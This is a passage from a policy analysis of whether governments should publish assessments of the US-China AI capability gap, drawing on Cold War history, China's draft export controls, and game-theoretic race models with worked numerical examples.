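- In 1993 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified on its review of American nuclear weapons programmes. It concluded that the Pentagon had overstated the Soviet threat to American missile silos and submarines. The auditors were examining the case for the weapons rather than the booklet, but the booklet had helped to make that case to the public.

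Although the Pentagon exaggerated some things, Western warnings about the Warsaw Pact's tanks were broadly right. Soviet officials had long insisted that the Pact and NATO were roughly equal in Europe. In January 1989 the Pact published its own figures, which listed 59,470 tanks for itself and 30,690 for NATO. Two months earlier, NATO had put the Pact's total at about 51,500, though the two sides counted somewhat different things.

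The booklets support the case for publishing because, unlike a vague warning about Soviet science, their claims were specific enough to test. A visitor could measure the laser, but the visit took place years after the Pentagon first made the claim, and only because the Soviet government had become more open. By then, Congress had passed most of the decade's defence budgets.

CAISI's claims about open-weight models are much easier to test, because outsiders can run the public benchmarks themselves and would probably find a large error within weeks. Claims about unreleased Chinese models would be more like the claims about the laser. Readers would have to trust the government for years, and the office making the claims might well be asking for money at the same time.

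### Whether readers would correct their beliefs

The Kimi K3 assessment of July 2026 is a small test of whether publication makes debate better informed, because it was published during a public argument. Some of the coverage was very good. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gave the scores on the browser-attack test: 76.2% for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. It explained that Kimi K3 had completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and that the simulation was unrealistic because nobody was defending the network. InternetUA reported most of the same results alongside Sacks's interpretation of them, so Ukrainian readers could see that the tests covered only cyber capabilities.

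In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus wrote that he didn't doubt the CAISI report but was troubled by Sacks's interpretation of it. He thought China was closing the gap for reasons other than American regulation. If the accountability argument is right, we should expect exchanges like this one, in which both sides accept the measurement and argue about the policy. But Sacks used the result more loosely, to support a claim about American models in general, including unreleased ones.

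UK AISI's other report that month, on how far open-weight models lag in cyber, was reported less accurately. NDTV presented it as being about Chinese and American models in general, without mentioning cyber, and quoted the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who said the gap was "collapsing exponentially", from 10 months to 4, and would soon be gone. Padmanabhuni had compared the top of UK AISI's older range (6 to 10 months) with the bottom of its newer one (4 to 7). The midpoints fell from 8 months to 5.5, and two estimates aren't enough to show that a decline is exponential.

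UK AISI had published both ranges in full and had warned readers not to apply them beyond cyber, so more detail in the report would not have prevented this mistake. A government can reduce such mistakes by stating a finding's limits in the same sentence as the number, where they are harder to leave out, but it can't stop people from choosing the ends of a range that suit their argument.

One reply is that publication can be worthwhile without changing most readers' minds. Most people will never read an assessment, but a committee member questioning a minister can, and so can a reporter checking whether "months to weeks" is right. Before CAISI's reports, they could cite a leaderboard or an anonymous official. Now they can cite a dated figure, with its method, that the government has to defend or correct.

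The effect of publication on public debate can be modest. On 27 July, four days after the Kimi K3 assessment, the Washington Examiner published an opinion article headlined *China blows past America on AI* (2026). Its second sentence acknowledged that the Commerce Department still had the United States in the lead.

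## What publication tells a rival

Chinese officials and AI developers can read an American assessment as easily as American voters can. They might learn from it how the US government gets its information, or which of their own weaknesses to fix. Its conclusion might also lead them to race harder, or they might not believe it.

### How the government got its information

In May 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to a cipher that British codebreakers couldn't read, and Britain lost most of its access to high-level Soviet diplomatic messages for years. Moscow already knew what was in the telegrams, so the damage came from its learning that Britain could read them.

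CAISI's tests of released models carry almost none of this risk. Everyone knows that CAISI can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and run it, so publishing the results doesn't reveal a secret source.

Judgements about unreleased models, by contrast, can expose a source if they are too specific. In a hypothetical case, an American agency intercepts a message giving an unreleased Moonshot model's score on an internal test, 61.3%, which only 12 people at the company have seen. If the agency publishes the score, Moonshot can limit its investigation to those 12 people and their computers. If the agency writes only that Moonshot probably has a better model than its last release, it exposes very little, because any outsider could have guessed that from the company's release schedule.

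Vague wording doesn't remove the whole risk. If the official estimate of China's lag fell from eight months to four even though no new Chinese model had come out, Chinese readers could infer that the United States had new secret evidence, and roughly when it arrived. A mistaken estimate can also be informative. If the United States announced with high confidence that China had no secret model as good as the best American one, and a Chinese military laboratory did have one, the laboratory would learn that its security was working.

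Governments can often publish a conclusion and keep the evidence secret, though fewer people will then believe it. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), argue that whether a state should reveal a secret military capability depends partly on how easily its rival could counter it. The same reasoning applies to intelligence sources, since a company can replace a compromised messaging system in a week but can't easily stop a data centre from giving off heat.

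### Where the rival is weak

Chinese developers already know most of what CAISI could tell them about their weaknesses. They can run the public benchmarks themselves, and some Chinese experts discuss the results openly. China Daily reports that Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, said Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. He added that developers lose time adapting their models to the different software systems that Chinese chips use.

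CAISI's held-out tests do give DeepSeek new information. DeepSeek had never seen the tasks in PortBench, so V4 Pro's weak score was evidence that its good results on public coding tests didn't fully carry over to unfamiliar work. DeepSeek can't practise on those tasks, but it knows they involve rewriting command-line tools in another programming language, so it could write similar ones. If it trained V4 Pro's successor on them, the next PortBench score would exaggerate the model's general improvement. That would probably do more harm to CAISI's measurements than to the American lead.

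A rival may learn more from American models' scores than from its own models' scores. When CAISI and UK AISI published the strongest models' results on browser attacks alongside those of Moonshot's Kimi K3, Moonshot learned how much better a model could do on them. That might help it decide whether to use scarce chips on the problem. But American companies advertise many such results anyway.

The Chinese government may have more to learn than Chinese companies do. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, while DeepSeek's technical report put it at three to six months and CAISI put it at eight. An official in Beijing who allocates chips hears mostly from people who want them, and he could check their claims against an American figure, even a suspect one. If he had believed Zhang's estimate but came to believe CAISI's, he might spend a lot more.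 Beijing could also estimate the gap itself, since Chinese researchers commonly reach American models through overseas proxies, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026).

### How the rival might respond

If the United States publishes an assessment and China believes it, China's best response depends on the size of the gap and on what China thinks the United States will do with a lead.

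If the United States says it is far ahead, China might stop trying to match the best American model and concentrate on spreading AI through its economy. It might also fear what the United States would do with such an advantage, and look for a shortcut such as stealing a model's weights. It would have little reason to join a mutual pause, because a pause would keep it in second place. Some Chinese experts already think Americans on both sides of the debate about slowing AI want to contain China, according to *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

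**If the United States says it is slightly ahead,** China probably has the most reason to speed up, because one good model could put it in front. China could also expect Congress to respond with tighter chip controls, which would give it reason to stockpile chips first. An official who announces a small lead to get money from Congress may therefore help to shrink that lead.

**The United States says it is level with its rival.** Limits are easier to negotiate when they wouldn't lock in an advantage for either side. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. But each side could count the other's missile silos from space, and the numbers changed slowly. In AI, the next release could put one country ahead, and neither can count the other's unreleased models.

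**If the United States says it is behind**, China could slow down and spend more on safety. It might instead expect a crash programme like the American response to Sputnik, the first satellite, and try to make the most of its lead before the Americans caught up. It would also have reason to stop giving its technology away. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors sees something like this in Beijing's draft export controls, which he says target industries "where China holds a growing edge" (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)).

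In all four cases China has some reason to speed up, and in three of them it also has some reason to relax or negotiate. So the claim that publishing a large lead deters a rival, or that admitting a small one provokes it, needs evidence about the particular rival. If China already believes the figure, publication should matter less, since China learns only that the Americans believe it too, although that can be important news, as it was in 1961.

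### Gilpatric's speech

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defence, told a meeting of business leaders in Virginia that the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Even after a surprise attack, he said, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He listed US forces including 600 heavy bombers, dozens of ICBMs and six submarines carrying 96 missiles. He didn't mention the satellite photographs that had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

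The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. While Americans believed in the missile gap, he could use it to press them to leave West Berlin. In *To Move a Nation* (1967), Roger Hilsman, who then ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, explains why officials decided to let Khrushchev know that they no longer believed him. They thought this might lead him to build missiles faster, but they considered it more dangerous to let him go on believing that his bluff had worked, because he might push too far over Berlin. According to Hilsman, Soviet leaders knew that they were behind and were frightened because the Americans now knew it too.

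Two days after Gilpatric's speech, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Communist Party congress that the threat did not frighten his country, and on 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. But Khrushchev had announced that test and dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech caused neither decision.

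In May 1962 the Soviet leadership decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. It planned 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which the Soviet Union had in much greater numbers than ICBMs and which could reach much of the United States from there. Historians disagree about how far the speech contributed:

- Hilsman saw the deployment as a quick and cheap way to repair the imbalance that the Americans had exposed.
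- Michael Beschloss, in *The Crisis Years* (1991), is more critical of Kennedy. He argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev in public and put him under pressure to do something dramatic.
- John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), gives more weight to Khrushchev's attachment to the Cuban revolution. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba in April 1961, and Khrushchev had reason to expect another.
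- Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), find both motives. So do Khrushchev's own memoirs.

The October 1961 speech probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba, but he would have had a reason to send them without it, since he already knew how few ICBMs he had. Until then, he could get some of the benefits of a large missile force by bluffing. Once the speech ended that, he needed real missiles within range.

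CAISI's reports pose much less of this kind of threat. Chinese companies release their best models, or something close to them, so there isn't much of a bluff for CAISI to expose. The comparison would be closer if Beijing had hinted at a powerful secret model and Washington had then announced that it didn't exist.

### Whether the rival would believe it

Hilsman writes that American officials also briefed allied governments on the Soviet missile numbers, and deliberately included some governments that they knew Soviet spies had penetrated. Soviet intelligence would then get the message of Gilpatric's public speech from its own spies as well.

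A government can easily say that it is ahead in AI, and it would often like its rival to believe this whether or not it is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk generally conveys less information as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should learn from a statement:

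odds that the speaker is ahead, after the statement = odds before × P(statement if ahead) / P(statement if behind).

Suppose a government claims the lead 99% of the time when it is ahead and 80% of the time when it is behind, and otherwise says it is behind. A reader starts with even odds that the government is ahead. All these probabilities are invented.

| What the government does | P(statement if ahead) | P(statement if behind) | What the reader should conclude |
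|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be ahead | 99% | 80% | 55% likely to be ahead |
| Admits to being behind | 1% | 20% | 95% likely to be behind |
| Claims to be ahead, when outsiders could expose a false claim | 99% | 10% | 91% likely to be ahead |

The claim to be ahead barely changes the reader's estimate, because the government would probably have made it whether or not it was true. The admission changes that estimate a lot, since the government would hardly ever make it falsely. In the last row, the government makes a false claim only 10% of the time, because other people can rerun its tests and embarrass it.

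An admission is persuasive only if it is against the speaker's interest. An agency that wants a bigger budget gains by saying the country is falling behind, as the US Air Force did in 1960, and a Chinese analyst would know this. CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than a comparable American model is a better example, since it is hard to see what CAISI or the Commerce Department gained from it.

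A record of accuracy also helps, but it takes years to build. CAISI has published comparisons only since September 2025, and the best check on them so far is UK AISI's finding of similar lags in cyber capabilities. A British signature on the Kimi K3 assessment probably helps a little with readers in other countries, but it may not help much in Beijing, where officials are unlikely to regard Britain as neutral.

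### How Chinese officials and media have answered

Beijing does not appear to have officially answered CAISI's 8-month figure, but it replied within a day to the American advisory on distillation. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she hadn't read the reports, but that China's progress came from self-reliance and cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The Commerce Ministry was harsher, and called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, and took the advisory as a sign of American anxiety, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

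Neither ministry offered its own measurement of the gap. The advisory accused named companies of wrongdoing and could have led to sanctions, so Beijing had more reason to answer it than to dispute a test score.

Chinese state media do discuss who is ahead, and they like to cite private rankings:

- In June 2026 People's Daily's *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) celebrated a Chinese model that ranked second in the world at coding, behind only the best American one.
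- On 19 October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. A day later, Global Times' *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026) replied that a new DeepSeek model had just outscored Claude Opus 5 on a web development leaderboard.
- In October China Daily quoted the statement in Stanford's AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed".

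Western figures are useful to these outlets because a foreign source has no obvious reason to flatter China. For the same reason, an American government statement that the two countries were level would be more valuable to them than any leaderboard.

In September, the Chinese site Huxiu published a translation of a CNAS report on the security risks of Chinese AI and treated it as both an admission and propaganda. In its headline, Huxiu called the report a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing on two fronts, although the translated text placed the leading Chinese models behind those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In its introduction, Huxiu warned readers that the report did not represent objective facts and that its talk of threats served to lobby for suppressing China. CNAS isn't part of the government, but Chinese readers might react to an official report in much the same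 way.

None of this shows that an American assessment has changed Chinese policy. A Chinese regulation drafted in October 2026 could give such an assessment a more direct effect.

### Rankings in China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three thresholds:

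- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top 10 in public evaluations.

The third threshold would give published rankings legal effect. The draft counts evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations in China and abroad, and by large industrial platforms. These evaluations can cover overall performance, specialised capabilities, usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft doesn't name a ranking body. It would use a model's rank at the time of export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm. The Straits Times seems to read the thresholds as covering only models trained on "important data", but Akin and ChinaTalk treat such data separately.

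For several leading developers, including DeepSeek, a top-10 ranking is the only licensing threshold that current models could meet. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model has reached 10^26 operations, and that the largest used about a fifth of that. Only four have more than 2 trillion parameters, and none of those is from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

Staying out of every top 10 would be hard. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. China Daily reports at least five Chinese models in OpenRouter's top 10. If OpenRouter counts as a large industrial platform, popularity alone could bring a cheap and fairly weak model under the controls.

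A CAISI assessment might count as well. Chinese officials would decide whether CAISI is a mainstream testing organisation, and so far it has published scores for selected models, not a top 10. If it did publish one, a good result could help to bring a Chinese model under licence. A bad result would hardly free it, because ChinaTalk thinks a high place on any one measure could be enough. Kimi K3's quick slide down Artificial Analysis's ranking, which The Korea Times reported, suggests that a model could also move out of a top 10 quickly. (Kimi K3 itself would still need a licence, because it has more than 2 trillion parameters.)

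The practical effect is small for now. The catalogue was still a draft on 20 November. But the Commerce Ministry told reporters that companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and that they must judge for themselves whether a technology qualifies. So a ranking may already determine whether a company has to register. The ministry also says that the controls aren't aimed at any country and won't cover technology already in the public domain, and that open-source releases will get nearly automatic approval. Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model through its developer's online service.

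A high rank would therefore add little more than paperwork for most open-weight developers, unless Beijing later withdrew the automatic approval. If it did, an American ranking could help keep the best Chinese models inside China, where CAISI couldn't download them for its next comparison.

### Allies and foreign buyers

Other governments and companies may use an assessment to decide whose models to buy. MacCarthy writes that the State Department has told American embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. He doubts that other countries will give those models up, because Washington has shown that it can use export controls to cut off access to American ones. An assessment showing a larger American lead wouldn't remove that concern. A bank in Jakarta might accept that American models are eight months ahead and still prefer one that it can keep running whatever Washington decides.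 MacCarthy's article is an opinion piece, and there is little direct evidence of how buyers respond to CAISI's reports.

CAISI's report on V4 Pro could have helped DeepSeek's sales, because it gave buyers official evidence of the model's low price. The Decoder suggested that a cheap model that is good enough might become more attractive than the best one at a premium price. But China's draft export controls give the same buyers a reason for caution. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses using Chinese models now face uncertainty about future releases and deployment.

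American allies also need to know how long they have before a rival can use a capability against them. An ally that planned its network defences around GLM-5.2's overall lag would have overestimated its time to prepare by about two months, because the model was closer to the American frontier in cyber than it was overall.

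## Whether knowing the gap makes a race safer

An announcement about the AI gap can give a rival reasons both to speed up and to relax. Game theorists have studied which effect is stronger in races where haste can cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to its abstract, the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The body of the report qualifies this claim, which on its own would seem to count against publishing any assessment.

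### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

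A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

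- It can lose. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, which is worth just under *s* − Δ.

The follower prefers to lose if *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

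*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

This matches the formula in the report, which explains the point in words. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower has no reason to overtake, because it would get no more from winning than the 0.2 it would get from losing. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 from losing but almost 0.4 from winning, so it would overtake. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is zero.

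A lead of 1 in this model is the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Applying the formula to a lead in months therefore requires knowing how many months a developer could save by dropping them. If it could save 16 months, an 8-month lead is a Δ of 0.5, and at the same enmity the leader can be completely safe. If it could save 40 months, the same lead is a Δ of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 60%. CAISI's estimate provides the 8-month lead but not the number of months a developer could save, which would be much harder to measure.

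### What more information does to the average risk

A single race can be close or one-sided, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over many possible races. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

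| µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. Compared with keeping capabilities private, making them public reduces the risk in the first row, raises it in the second and fourth, and leaves it unchanged in the third. The abstract's claim is therefore too strong. According to the report's own discussion of enmity, public information can be safer than private information when both µ and *e* are low.

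The reason is that private and public information cause different teams to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. For such a team to win, all the others must be weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if a rival is close behind. Such a close rival also becomes less likely as µ grows, but more slowly.

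The no-information column isn't a realistic policy option. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Frontier developers now test their own models constantly, and a government can't take that knowledge away. The useful comparison is between private and public information, and neither is safer in every case in the race model.

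### How much luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and each has a performance *k* equal to its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 4, a state that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins 69% of the time. If *m* is 20, it wins 98% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level approaches min(1, Δ/*e*), the same as before.

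Luck weakens the incentive to cut safety. Suppose two states have equal capability and equal safety *s*, so each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *mse*ε/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because half the time the state would have won anyway and now has a less safe AI. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*me*), with *s* capped at 1. With an enmity *e* of 0.5, evenly matched states are completely safe at *m* = 4, but at *m* = 20, where luck matters less, their safety is 0.2.

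If the states are unequal, the equilibrium (the pair of choices that neither state wants to depart from) has no such simple formula, but it can still be found numerically. The next table shows the chance of disaster when both states know the gap and enmity is 0.5.

| Decisiveness *m* | No lead | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| 10 | 60% | 51% | 15% |
| 20 | 80% | 64% | 17% |
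| No luck | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The rows for 10 and 20 show the two opposing effects of disclosure that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. The risk falls when rivals learn that they are far apart, because they compete less, and rises when they learn that they are close, because they cut corners to win. At a decisiveness of 4, the size of the gap hardly affects the risk, because neither state can gain much by being reckless.

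A large lead makes a race completely safe only if luck plays no part in who wins. At a decisiveness of 10 and a lead of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.91, but the follower's is 0.57, and the follower wins about one race in six.

Averaged over all possible gaps, public information is safer than private information in less decisive races and can be more dangerous in decisive ones. In the paper's main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two once decisiveness passes about 6. But the 2013 formulas, which describe the limit with no luck, give a risk of about 49% for both at these settings. So in this example, publication adds risk in races that are fairly decisive but still involve some luck, and the added risk fades as the luck disappears.

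Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and its scientists had stopped publishing.

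Frontier AI is probably more like 1942 than 1939 in this respect, since developers mostly improve a known kind of system with more computing power and better training. If so, disclosing that a race is close is more dangerous now than it would have been ten years ago. But nobody has measured the decisiveness of the AI race, and DeepSeek's results in January 2025 suggest that a developer with far fewer chips can still do unexpectedly well.

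The paper's historical cases are weaker than its mathematics. The paper cites the missile race of the 1950s as a case where secrecy about a large gap led to a dangerous build-up, and suggests that the Soviet Union might have prevented it by credibly sharing its real capabilities. But the United States deployed most of its Minuteman missiles after it had learned how few missiles the Soviets had. The paper's example of a close public race is the space race after Sputnik, which it concedes probably carried less risk than many other races.

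Two further results make a publicly known lead look less reassuring. Stafford and colleagues found in an earlier model, as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Most of these calculations also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues included the loser's safety, the race became more dangerous whatever the states knew about each other. This version seems closer to AI, where a developer in second place could also lose control of a dangerous model.

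### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In the models so far, capability is fixed and each side chooses how careful to be. In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when rivals would slow down or stop without an outside authority to make them. They model two profit-seeking companies, though they write in both papers that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In both, the outcome depends mainly on how soon each company can see what the other is doing.

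In the first model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The further the leading technology goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Beyond a certain point, each would rather stop, as long as the other does too.

If each company can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point where it would want to stop if it had nobody to race. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and want to stop too. If detection is too slow, neither company may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. With faster but imperfect monitoring, both always stop eventually, though each would prefer to stop second. Under a further condition on profits, the overshoot shrinks at least in proportion to the average delay in detection.

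Faster detection doesn't always help, because each company may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, both companies race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever. In that case, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company then does better by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped than by stopping first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

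The second model allows companies to change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than capabilities can. A disaster is possible only when capabilities are ahead of safety, so two companies that advance together at the speed of safety research face no risk. The paper calls this pacing. Whether it can last depends mostly on how dangerous racing would be:

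- If racing carries little risk, pacing fails, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does.
- At intermediate risk, the companies may either pace or race. Pacing lasts because each expects that the other would respond to cheating by racing.
- At high risk, pacing can last, and permanent racing no longer makes sense in the paper's main version of the game.

The paper then supposes that each company's capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, until the company deploys them. Whatever the lag, pacing fails at low risk and lasts at high risk. At intermediate risk, it lasts only if the lag is short enough, because a company that cheats can advance at full speed for the whole lag before its rival finds out. The cheater keeps the resulting lead even if the rival then races too.

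The paper's formula also shows how much the length of the lag can matter. In one illustration, a company's profits grow at rate 2 with its own capability and fall at rate 1 with its rival's, the discount rate is 3, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If the risk is also constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the longest lag at which pacing still lasts is 0.09 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.6, 0.27 at a rate of 0.75, and 0.61 at a rate of 0.9. Companies can therefore keep pacing under more secrecy when they have more to fear from a race. Only this pattern is informative, because the units don't correspond to months and the discount rate is far higher than any real company's.

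Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. A company deciding whether to go on pacing needs to know if its rival has started to speed up, and a ranking of who was ahead last spring wouldn't show that.

Publishing the research itself would go further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, though they would take 69 under a common rule. If every company published its capability findings at once, all three would slow to the 69-month pace, because none of them could get ahead. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario with assumed values, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out. The mechanism is still clear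 enough, but a published score doesn't trigger it, because a follower that learns it is eight months behind doesn't gain the findings it needs to catch up.

### An experiment on falling behind

Models of this kind assume that people calculate their best response, but real people may not. Between June 2024 and July 2025, Fernández Domingos and Han paid people to play a simple race online (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). They recruited 471 participants and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

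Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In each round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

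The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90% to choose Safe more often than players facing 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time (Cohen's *d*, the difference in standard deviations, was −0.03). Players in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Players' appetite for financial risk, measured separately, didn't predict Unsafe choices either.

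The players seem to have underestimated the danger, or cared a lot about winning. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would have earned 59 units each on average over a race of typical length, compared with about 7 each for two who always chose Unsafe.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after seeing their main hypotheses fail. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent in that round raised the chance to about 65% (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002).

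The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. The coefficient was −0.296 for each step ahead, with a *p*-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 limit. The *p*-value rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. In simpler versions of the analysis, which ignored how the effect might depend on earlier choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

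A possible explanation from the full analysis is that players who had just chosen Unsafe became more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead, not when they were behind. So the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development applies at most to players who had been cautious until then. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their estimates are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

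The experiment can't show whether disclosure makes a race safer, because every player could always see the opponent's position and previous choice. To test that, researchers would have to hide the positions from some pairs and compare the results. Each setback also harmed only the player who had it, whereas the disasters in the models harm everyone. The experiment does provide some evidence that people respond more to what a rival does than to how far ahead the rival is.

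### Applying the models to real assessments

In the models, each contestant learns the true gap and then chooses its own level of safety. An assessment such as CAISI's compares countries, but companies make most decisions about safety, and a leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company.

The formula also works with several rivals. The leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/*e* for each of them, so the rival with the smallest ratio sets the limit. Suppose that a leading American company is 0.1 ahead of an American rival with an enmity of 0.4, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 0.8. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.25 and the Chinese one to 0.5. News that the Chinese company was further behind than expected would not change the leader's limit, and news that it was closer would lower the limit only if the lead over it was below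 0.2.

Real assessments are also too imprecise for the formula. Most published estimates of the American lead over China fall between 4 and 8 months. If dropping all precautions would save a developer 16 months and enmity is 0.5, an 8-month lead allows complete safety, while a 4-month lead means a 50% chance of disaster. The models don't cover how a leader should act on such a range. A leader very afraid of losing would probably plan for 4 months, so a vague assessment could lead to nearly as much corner-cutting as an accurate report of a small lead.

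The publisher is also one of the contestants, and it may be biased in either direction. Take a true lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5, which normally means a 60% chance of disaster, and suppose that the leader believes its own government while the follower knows the truth:

- If the government says that the lead is 0.1, perhaps to get more money from its legislature, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2. It still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 80%.
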